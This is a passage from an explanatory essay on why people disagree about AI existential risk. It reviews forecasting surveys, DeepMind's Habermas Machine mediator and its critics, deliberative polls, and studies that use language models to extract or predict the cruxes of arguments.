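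The wider definition and the longer period both narrow the gap between the camps, and the survey lets us roughly separate their effects. The camps' initial forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of 250. For the wider list of outcomes by the same date, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, a factor of less than five. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces the factor to 1.3. Measured by these ratios, most of the narrowing comes from no longer requiring that nearly everybody dies.

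A large gap remained when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, so the dispute isn't about definitions. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. The skeptics doubted that AI would kill so many people soon. They expected that in 2450 AI would overtake humans as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. Three skeptics answered "never".

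Despite disagreeing about the risk, both camps thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Skeptics thought the remaining tasks, slow progress in robotics and the time deployment takes would hold AI back. They also gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist but not be widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned.

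This disagreement reflected different habits of reasoning. Skeptics said that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied the probabilities of those steps to get a small number. Concerned participants did the same with the many things they said must go right for humanity to survive. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that a species several hundred thousand years old would vanish within decades, while concerned participants thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter. Neither a discussion thread about whether AI would need robots to take over nor a forecasting question that resolves in 2030 will settle which of these is the natural starting point.

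The agreement about the next thousand years deserves caution, because nobody has shown that people can forecast at that range, and two people who both say "about a third" may mean little more than that they are very uncertain. But it gives the camps some common ground. Several skeptics said they considered even a 1% risk far too high, so they and the concerned participants might support some of the same precautions even if they never agree on the probability.

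### What has happened to the forecasts since

Most of the project's cruxes have a deadline in 2030, but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have already come due and offer earlier evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

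This supports the experts' view on the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't carry over neatly to extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about the long-term risks as those who did badly, so a bystander can't use short-term accuracy to choose between the camps.

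Superforecasters have been changing their minds about AI since then. FRI now surveys a separate, larger panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The median superforecaster now expects human-level AI in 2047, three years earlier than the median expert does.

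AI was progressing faster than even these forecasts. The same panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours on May 8, while the survey was still open.

Forecasters can expect AI to become more important without expecting it to become deadlier, and about 70% of the superforecasters thought its effect on the United States would be positive. In the next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and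 10% if it is fast.

None of these figures settles the skeptics' top crux, which is whether superforecasters from the original tournament put the probability of extinction itself at 5% or more. The figures do suggest that experts and superforecasters have moved closer on AI's importance and on large accidents. But the panel's experts were not chosen for being worried about AI, so the narrowing gap can't show that the two camps of 2023 have moved toward each other.

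### An evening at Harvard

Other people do change their estimates after hearing arguments, and much faster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of MIRI, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the five alignment researchers named in FRI's crux. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

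About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in the survey both before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies keep developing AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than it appears from those figures. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

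People who knew less about the subject raised their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimates, nobody lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimates and the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Together with FRI's project, these results might suggest, though they don't establish, that explicit argument changes the views of newcomers but not of people who have already taken a side.

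The Harvard survey isn't enough on its own to support that conclusion. It had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject or a talk by a skeptic. One of the survey's two authors gave the talk, and people may feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when people impressed by the talk might well have decided that they had known little before it.

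The starting estimates are also puzzling, because newcomers and experienced participants began with similar ones. If an hour of argument lastingly raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, people who had already heard a great deal of argument should have started higher. Perhaps they had heard the other side too, or perhaps the effect fades within weeks. A follow-up survey would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

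Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which did have control groups, are better evidence that newcomers can change their views. For people who already know the arguments, the lack of movement in FRI's project is hard to dismiss, given how much time they spent. That doesn't mean they were stubborn, because someone who has already weighed an argument shouldn't change her estimate when she hears it again, and eight weeks of discussion gave the participants few new facts about AI. Some of them did change their estimates in response to news.

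The reading is plausible, but experienced disputants seem to wait for evidence, while newcomers respond to the arguments themselves. FRI's design served the disputants well by getting them to say in advance which evidence they were waiting for. This took moderators, pay and about 1,200 hours of work. Language models may be able to do some of this work, and *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a trial of AI help in a dispute between psychologists. On a public forum, where the mix of people is different, two veterans can argue for weeks without either conceding anything, while the newcomers reading along form their first opinion from whichever comment they see at the top.

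## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts statements for a divided group

The Habermas Machine, a system from the AI lab Google DeepMind, is an AI mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion in private instead of posting in a forum thread, and a language model drafts a statement for all of them to endorse. The designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they interpret as arguing that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

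### From private opinions to a joint statement

The groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round went like this:

1. Each member had five minutes to write a paragraph giving their position, and most added reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. DeepMind had trained it on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.
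3. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank the 16 candidates, judging from that member's own paragraph.
4. The software combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and kept the winner. It ran this process several times, so the members had a few statements to compare.
5. The members rated and ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's favorite.
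6. Each member privately wrote a critique of the favorite. The machine then drafted new statements from the opinions, the favorite and the critiques, and the members ranked those too. Finally they chose between the original favorite and the best revision.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time, and a draft that would beat every other one wins. If no draft would, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories. Two nearly identical drafts can't split the vote and let a third one win.

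Suppose three people who worry about AI risk and two skeptics rank three drafts: "Nobody could stop a superintelligence", "People could always stop one", and a compromise saying that the decisions made before anyone builds one matter most. Everyone ranks the compromise second. Under the Schulze method, the worried members' draft beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins, although two of the five members like it least. If just one worried member preferred the compromise, the compromise would win. Polis, which scores statements by their support in every opinion group, would favor the compromise in both cases, as long as everyone found it acceptable. So the Schulze method alone does little for a minority, and any concessions to the skeptics have to come from the drafting and the critiques.

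### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members compared one statement by the machine with one by their mediator and chose the machine's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

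According to the article's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. But in the detailed results, the 155 judges rated the statements higher only for being clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

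Critiques made the statements better. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People may simply favor something they have put more work into, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revisions made with and without those critiques. Members ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

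Opinions also converged. If four of five members agree with a position such as "Taxes are too high" and one disagrees, the group scores 80 − 20 = 60 points for agreement. Groups gained about eight points on this measure on average. In the first experiment, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their positions didn't converge. But they couldn't reply to each other, so the control doesn't show that the machine does better than a conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that reading a joint statement brings people's opinions closer, whoever wrote it.

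To check how the machine treated minorities, the researchers used text-analysis software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Members still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

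A statement's position on a line shows which side it leans toward and how far, but not the reasons. A statement could give skeptics of AI risk their full weight by sounding moderate, yet leave out the premise that makes them skeptical.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit, selected to match the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. On five of them, opinion moved in the same direction across groups:

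| Position | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the rest, and views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts.

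The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, yet its members changed their minds more readily than FRI's forecasters did in eight weeks. The difference in topic probably explains much of this. A person can decide that prison matters less than she thought without learning anything new about prisons. Most participants had also presumably spent less time on prison policy than the forecasters had spent on extinction. So the result is weak evidence of how the machine would affect two people who have argued about AI for years.

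### Newer models and later systems

The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so its narrow lead over human mediators is weak evidence of what an AI mediator could do with the far stronger models of 2026. When the researchers tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, with instructions but no special training, it did worse than the trained Chinchilla. The designers credit most of the machine's success to the simulated election.

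A later reimplementation found less benefit from the election. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a version built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, for groups with fewer than five opinions. Increasing the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50 brought no clear improvement. A simpler method, which generates several statements and keeps the best, scored better on an automated measure at every number of statements. Software graded these statements, so the result doesn't contradict what people preferred in DeepMind's experiments, but it suggests that an election among drafts helps little if the model can't predict well how each person would vote.

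In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) gave most of the participants' remaining work to AI agents. One of the team, Michiel Bakker, also co-led the work on the Habermas Machine. On the team's public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then writes opinions and ranks statements on the user's behalf, often while the user is away. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote from their notes alone than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, apparently about AI safety, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on their users, so the language model's habits probably overrode the users' views. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion.

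The team also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using opinions from ten deliberations. Statements that the agents recognized as their own tended to be generic, and Low and colleagues conclude that naming an actor, a mechanism or a deadline reduces support. Their evidence is mixed. Two AI judges estimated how often the agents would prefer a deliberately specific statement to a plain one, and one estimated 26% while the other estimated 87%.

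Other researchers have put an AI facilitator into a live group chat. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two kinds of AI facilitator, although people who had one tended to say that AI made discussions more productive. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people had to pick the best candidate using information spread among their group's members. An AI that addressed the whole group did best at getting members to share the relevant facts, but only half of those groups had two or more members who ended up with all the facts that favored the right candidate. Something similar can happen in an argument about AI risk, where one person may be relying on an assumption that nobody else has heard.

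### Objections to the design

In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed criticism of the system. Members write twice and evaluate twice in each round, always alone, so nobody has to defend a reason to a person who rejects it. For many theorists of democracy, that is the whole point of deliberating. Tessler and colleagues reply that private writing avoids some familiar faults of meetings, such as unequal speaking time and pressure to conform, but they concede that it may lose the relationships people build in person. The Communications of the ACM post *Computation and Deliberation* likewise calls for AI to support the human side of deliberation.

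Palomo Hernández also objects that the designers treat agreement as the goal. The machine always returns a joint statement, so a group can't finish by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports that Habermas accused the researchers of misunderstanding his theory and using his name for publicity.

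The designers answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a settled disagreement. They have since suggested that a mediator could write "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This is a good answer to the claim that the machine can't report a disagreement. But DeepMind trained the machine to write statements that people endorse, and people may be more likely to endorse a statement that smooths over their disagreement than one that describes it accurately.

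Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different problem in a letter to *Science*, summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They suspect that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and so overestimate its objectivity. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could test the suspicion by showing people identical statements labeled as written by a human or by a machine. The designers have proposed letting participants see and correct the machine's predictions of how they would vote, which would help people judge whether their trust is justified.

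Using an AI mediator can also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they distrusted AI. This could be a serious problem for a discussion of AI risk, because the people most afraid of AI might stay away, and the statement would then express common ground only among everyone else.

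They would also have a particular reason to distrust this mediator, since Google is developing the technology in dispute. Palomo Hernández argues that research showing a benign use of AI makes the technology more attractive to the public and weakens demands to regulate it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that deliberative approaches overlook organized factions competing for power. Five people who represent AI companies, unions and safety groups are in a different position from five private citizens writing paragraphs about AI risk.

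People also don't always have equal stakes. The machine gives everyone's predicted ranking the same weight, which is what Tessler and colleagues mean by fairness. In a group deciding whether companies may replace workers with AI, a translator about to lose her job counts the same as a retired person who will hardly be affected. Giving her more weight would require deciding who has the most to lose. That is easy for extinction, because everyone alive has the same thing at stake, though people may still differ in how much they value future generations. It is harder for remedies, since a pause in AI development would cost an AI engineer her income and other people very little.

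The designers name further limits. The machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. It relies on people reporting their views honestly, and somebody who learned how it works might exaggerate to pull the statement toward their view. DeepMind tested only small groups, and optimizing for endorsement among thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. One proposed solution is to work in layers of small groups. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for agreement among clusters of tables. Participants could check the result at each layer, though a premise held by two people at every table might disappear in the first layer.

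### An AI that only chairs the meeting

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab gives software a smaller role. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a report on one such poll, describes Stanford's online platform, which runs video discussions among eight to ten people, manages the speaking queue, prompts those who haven't spoken, intervenes if somebody is rude, and helps each group write two questions for the experts. That poll took each participant about ten hours.

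In November 2025, the lab used the platform to ask 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash helped organize the forum, and nonprofit groups and academics vetted the briefing materials.

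Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks, but were cautious about medical and financial ones. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, during the deliberation they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to ones that guess them from location or language.

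Neither summary shows how much opinion changed, so it's unclear how many people became more open to riskier uses and how many would have accepted them on those terms all along. The companies involved sell or use AI agents, and the questions assumed that people would use them. The guiding questions didn't include whether anyone should build more autonomous systems, which is where the checkpoints objection starts.

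A smaller Stanford poll a month earlier was better suited to measuring change because it had control groups. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 Americans and a separate group of 52 people from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. Their control groups had 273 and 67 people. This design would be a good model for a poll on existential risk.

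Deliberative polls could also help researchers judge the Habermas Machine. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes comparing how people's views change when they talk to an AI with how other people's views changed in a deliberative poll on the same topic. If the changes are similar, the AI's influence is less worrying. Researchers could make this comparison for prisons and asylum, the two subjects on which opinion in the virtual assembly clearly changed.

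The two formats would probably help with cruxes in different ways. In a video call, someone can ask the economist why he is so sure that AI companies would stop in time, and the group can put the question to an expert. But the poll's results won't show that the question mattered unless it is in the survey. The Habermas Machine produces a text that outsiders can read, but participants can't ask each other such questions.

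### A joint statement on the checkpoints objection

Nobody seems to have tested the Habermas Machine on AI risk, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the invented engineer and economist join a group discussing whether people could step in before a superintelligence killed everyone. The engineer writes that the only safe time to stop is before anyone builds such a system, and that companies racing each other won't stop then. The economist writes that companies will stop long before then, because a disaster would ruin them too.

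A mediator looking for common ground might draft this:

"We believe people should keep control of advanced AI at every stage. Decisions made before a superintelligence exists matter most. Companies should halt development after a clear warning sign, and governments should be ready to make them."

Both could sincerely endorse the draft, and a government could act on its last sentence. But it omits the crux of the disagreement between the engineer and the economist, which is whether companies *would* halt, and includes only the claim that they *should*. This change will often occur in drafts about AI risk, because people who make different forecasts can easily want the same thing. The draft also omits their estimates of the risk, 20% and 1%, so a reader wouldn't know that one member considers the danger twenty times as likely as the other does.

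The critique stage might bring the crux back. The engineer could write, "I agree that they should, but I don't expect them to." A revised draft might then add, "We disagree about whether companies would halt without being forced to, and this is the main reason some of us are much more worried than others." The economist could endorse that too, since it's true. The finding that revised statements gave more weight to minorities is encouraging, at least if the engineer is in the minority.

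Two things could still go wrong. The engineer has seen only the statement, not the economist's paragraph. She might be satisfied with the first draft and never write the critique, particularly if she doesn't realize that he expects companies to stop. Or the model might draft the revision but predict that members would rank a version without the awkward sentence higher, because a general statement gives people less to object to.

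Agreement on AI risk would also be harder to interpret than agreement on prisons or the minimum wage. If the economist raised his estimate from 1% to 8% after reading a well-written group statement, he would have learned what four other people think, but nothing new about AI companies. Their views might be a good reason to raise it if they know the subject well. In a group of five members of the public, the change could be mere conformity, and the machine has no fact-checker to distinguish the two.

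It might help to ask members what would change their minds, as well as what their opinions are, and to have them rank the drafts by how accurately each one describes the disagreement. That criterion resembles Stray's test of whether a text represents each side fairly. The designers would need new training data, because the existing rankings record how much people agreed with the statements, and a good description of a dispute might score badly by that measure.

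## Language models that extract cruxes from arguments

The Habermas Machine works only with paragraphs that people write for it. But people have already explained their views on AI risk at length in essays, forum threads and interviews, and language models can read far more of this material than anyone has time for. Researchers have started using them to find the premises that a dispute depends on. The most detailed such study of AI risk is *Why They Disagree*, whose September 2026 version covers nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include AI researchers, executives and critics.

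### From interviews to premises

Three language models do the extraction. DeepSeek and Claude carry out each task independently, and GPT-4.1 compares their results and makes the final decision. They begin by summarizing what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's own remarks. From the summaries they extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, note how the premises combine, and sort the premises into five types:

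| Type | What it asserts | Example | Share left unstated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine (Yampolskiy) | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually (LeCun) | 4.9% |
| Causal | One thing leads to another or prevents it | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones (LeCun) | 32.3% |
| Definitional | What belongs under a term | Permanent control of a superintelligence is a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | 39.7% |
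| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | AI shouldn't replace human company in dating (the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman) | 42.5% |

The models also fill in premises that a speaker never stated. Yampolskiy, for example, argues that a guarantee of permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. This supports his case only if no complex software has ever done so, a premise he took for granted and the models added. In the study, the arguments for 76% of the conclusions include at least one added premise.

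The researchers justify adding premises by assuming that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent. This works well for the software premise, which hardly anyone would dispute. It is riskier for values and definitions, which speakers leave out most often, because several different ones might complete the same argument.

The models then pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, even if the two speakers have never met, and go through three steps:

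1. They check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
2. If not, they look for premises, one from each argument, that can't both be true. The researchers call each such clash a divergence and give it one of the five types.
3. For each divergence, they consider whether it would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. A divergence that would remain is a root.

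### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In the study's main example, LeCun concludes that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them by developing the technology step by step. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling a superintelligence is an unsolvable problem in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven divergences, three of which are roots:

- **A forecast.** LeCun expects systems to become as smart as a cat first and then gradually smarter, with engineers adding guardrails along the way. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, begin to modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
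- **A causal belief.** LeCun thinks that good AI systems could defeat rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure leaves no second chance.
- **A fact.** LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy's point about second chances implies that this record doesn't apply here.

The models traced the other four divergences to the forecast. One is about whether improving AI also makes it safer, as LeCun says is true of jet engines, or whether a self-modifying system could always get around a guarantee by storing some of its code elsewhere.

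This list is much easier to discuss than two long interviews recorded separately. The researchers also point out that the two men don't disagree about values, since both consider extinction unacceptable. But the roots have flaws. Superintelligence could arrive gradually and still modify itself later, so the two forecasts are compatible. If Yampolskiy accepted LeCun's forecast, he could still argue that nobody can verify self-modifying software with certainty, and most of the divergences that supposedly depend on the forecast would remain. The other two roots, one causal and one factual, both rest on Yampolskiy's premise about second chances.

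LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions also rest on different standards of safety. LeCun says the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever. Someone could believe both, as most people do about flying. The most important question between them may be how much safety is enough, which is partly a question of values, but the seven divergences don't include it.

A root is also not necessarily a crux, since settling it would make other divergences disappear but might not change either speaker's conclusion. LeCun has three separate arguments for his conclusion, so he could lose one and keep his opinion. The study has no probabilities that would show how much each root matters. If the invented engineer and economist had explained their views on the podcast, the models might have listed two roots, whether companies would halt after a warning sign and whether a certain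 off switch would work. Only the engineer's estimates show that the first matters far more to her than the second.

### Where optimists and pessimists collide

The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones and removed pairs that came from the same person, which left 9,182. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for AI and human relationships. In the other 18% of the pairs about existential risk, the apparent opponents could have agreed with each other.

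The guests spent more of their arguments on facts than on anything else, but facts were much less often the root of a disagreement. The table gives averages for the pairs that disagreed about existential risk:

| Type | Share of premises | Share of roots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | about 5.5% | about 4% |

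Causal beliefs and forecasts make up about 39% of the premises and two thirds of the roots. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, but the pattern held when the researchers repeatedly resampled the conclusions to check whether a few of them had produced it. In arguments about jobs, forecasts alone account for nearly half the roots. Values and definitions seem to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but that part of the study is too small to confirm this.

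One objection is that a method that relies on transcripts will miss conflicts over values that people leave unstated. The researchers answer that their models recover unstated values, and that FRI's participants, who had eight weeks to bring up such conflicts, also disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. This answer is fairly convincing for people who like arguing about the future of technology, as FRI's forecasters and most of Fridman's guests do, but less so for people who care mainly about surveillance or biased decisions.

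The models also grouped arguments that describe the same mechanism, and found 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. The most common pessimistic one, from 12 guests, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals pushes humanity aside. The most common optimistic one, from 10 guests, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. These two arguments don't contradict each other, because the first is about what a superintelligence would do and the second is about when one might exist. Two guests who accepted both might disagree only about whether to start worrying now.

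### Did the models get the speakers right?

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by each working through 30 of the summaries by hand and comparing their results with the models' version. In the output from November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and they found arguments the models had missed. In the output from June 2026, neither student had any reservations about 196 of 200 arguments, and neither found anything invented.

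This is a strong result for one step of the process. But models had also written the summaries, so the students couldn't notice if a summary had distorted the interview. The students also didn't check the later steps, in which models identify contradictions. The evidence for those steps is how often the models agree. DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in 74% of cases and located it in the same premises in 60%. The example of LeCun and Yampolskiy suggests that it would be worthwhile to have people check the roots, ideally the speakers themselves.

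Nobody seems to have tested whether the models favor one camp on AI risk. Another of the study's examples, which pairs the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky, gives skeptics some reason to complain. Andreessen argues that claims of AI doom are untestable and contradict themselves. The models attributed to him the unstated premise that such claims are unfounded speculation, which is also his conclusion, so his argument looks circular. The premises listed for Yudkowsky are all ones he stated. The models' description of the divergences also labels Yudkowsky's scenario "specific, testable" and part of it a "coherent causal pathway", which decides both disputed points in Yudkowsky's favor.

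One pair is weak evidence of a general bias, and a different pair might show the opposite. Using several models should cancel some of their individual leanings, which can be large, as Vlahos and colleagues found with articles about politicians. But any leaning that all three models share would remain, and all three come from companies that build the technology in dispute. Researchers could apply Stray's test by showing the extracted arguments to skeptics and worried readers and asking whether their own side is represented fairly.

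### Asking a model to name its cruxes

A person who wants to know the cruxes of the AI-risk debate is more likely to ask a chatbot than to analyze hundreds of interviews. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested a related ability, which is whether a model can name the cruxes of its own forecasts. If the same model answers a question several times, its answers vary. Reber and colleagues define a crux as a smaller question on which those answers disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They compared three ways of finding cruxes:

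1. **Asking in advance.** The model predicts which points its forecasts will disagree on, before anyone looks at a forecast.
2. **Reading one answer.** A model extracts the cruxes from a single forecast and its reasoning.
3. **Contrasting many answers.** A model compares the forecasts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which they take different sides.

The forecasts covered 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts for each, and 15 events on the public forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 for each. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux the model predicted was whether free throws would be decisive, and one that came from contrasting forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

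The researchers compared other lists of cruxes with a standard list, made by contrasting many answers. For each comparison, they took up to 25 cruxes from each list and used a separate model to group cruxes that the same evidence would settle. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and recalculated the overlap to find how much to expect if both lists were random draws from one collection.

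| Method | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: after shuffling | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: after shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Reading one answer | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

Asking in advance did much worse than chance on both sets of questions, and in 55 of the 59 games. Reading one answer did better. It matched the shuffled lists on Metaculus, but on the basketball questions it found only 29% of the cruxes that came from contrasting many answers.

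"Worse than chance" here means that the predicted cruxes were systematically different from those on which the forecasts disagreed. The predictions were still better than nonsense, since a list of random questions about the weather would have had no overlap at all. Vagueness explains only a little of the result. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap in basketball shrank from about 25 points to 16, but only because the shuffled figure fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

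A more serious limitation is that the study counts every crux equally. A disagreement about turnovers in one earlier game probably changes a forecast very little, and the predicted cruxes might include the few that matter most. Reber and colleagues say they haven't tested this. They also used mostly small models.

Still, the result is a reason to distrust a tool that lists "key cruxes" on request. A chatbot asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, and what its estimate depends on, might name the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment, even though its estimates vary because some answers assume that companies will halt and others don't. A more careful tool would generate a dozen answers and compare them. In basketball, five of the nine forecasts were enough to find 61% of the distinct cruxes, so the extra computation isn't prohibitive.

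This may not apply to AI risk, because the questions were about sports and current events. A model has probably read hundreds of essays about the cruxes of AI risk and none about those of a particular basketball game, so on AI risk it might produce a better list or just repeat the essays. Even if it listed its own cruxes perfectly, they could differ from those of the people arguing. The closest equivalent of contrasting many model answers to find people's cruxes is to contrast what many people have said, as the podcast study does.

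### Scoring a crux by the market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the questions that models propose are useful, regardless of what the models' own forecasts depend on. Its score is a version of FRI's value of information. Ezra Karger worked on both *CruxBench* and FRI's study of AI risk.

The researchers took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price estimates the probability. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should have an answer within a given 30-day period. Another model then searched the news to find whether and when the answer came out. The crux's score is the KL divergence between the average price in the 24 hours before the answer and the average in the 24 hours after. A crux that could not be resolved scored zero.

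FRI's forecasters estimated what they would believe under either answer, but a market shows only how the price moved after the answer that occurred. A single score can therefore mislead, because unlikely answers move the price more than likely ones. The average score over many questions should still approach the true value of information if the prices are sound and the crux caused the movement.

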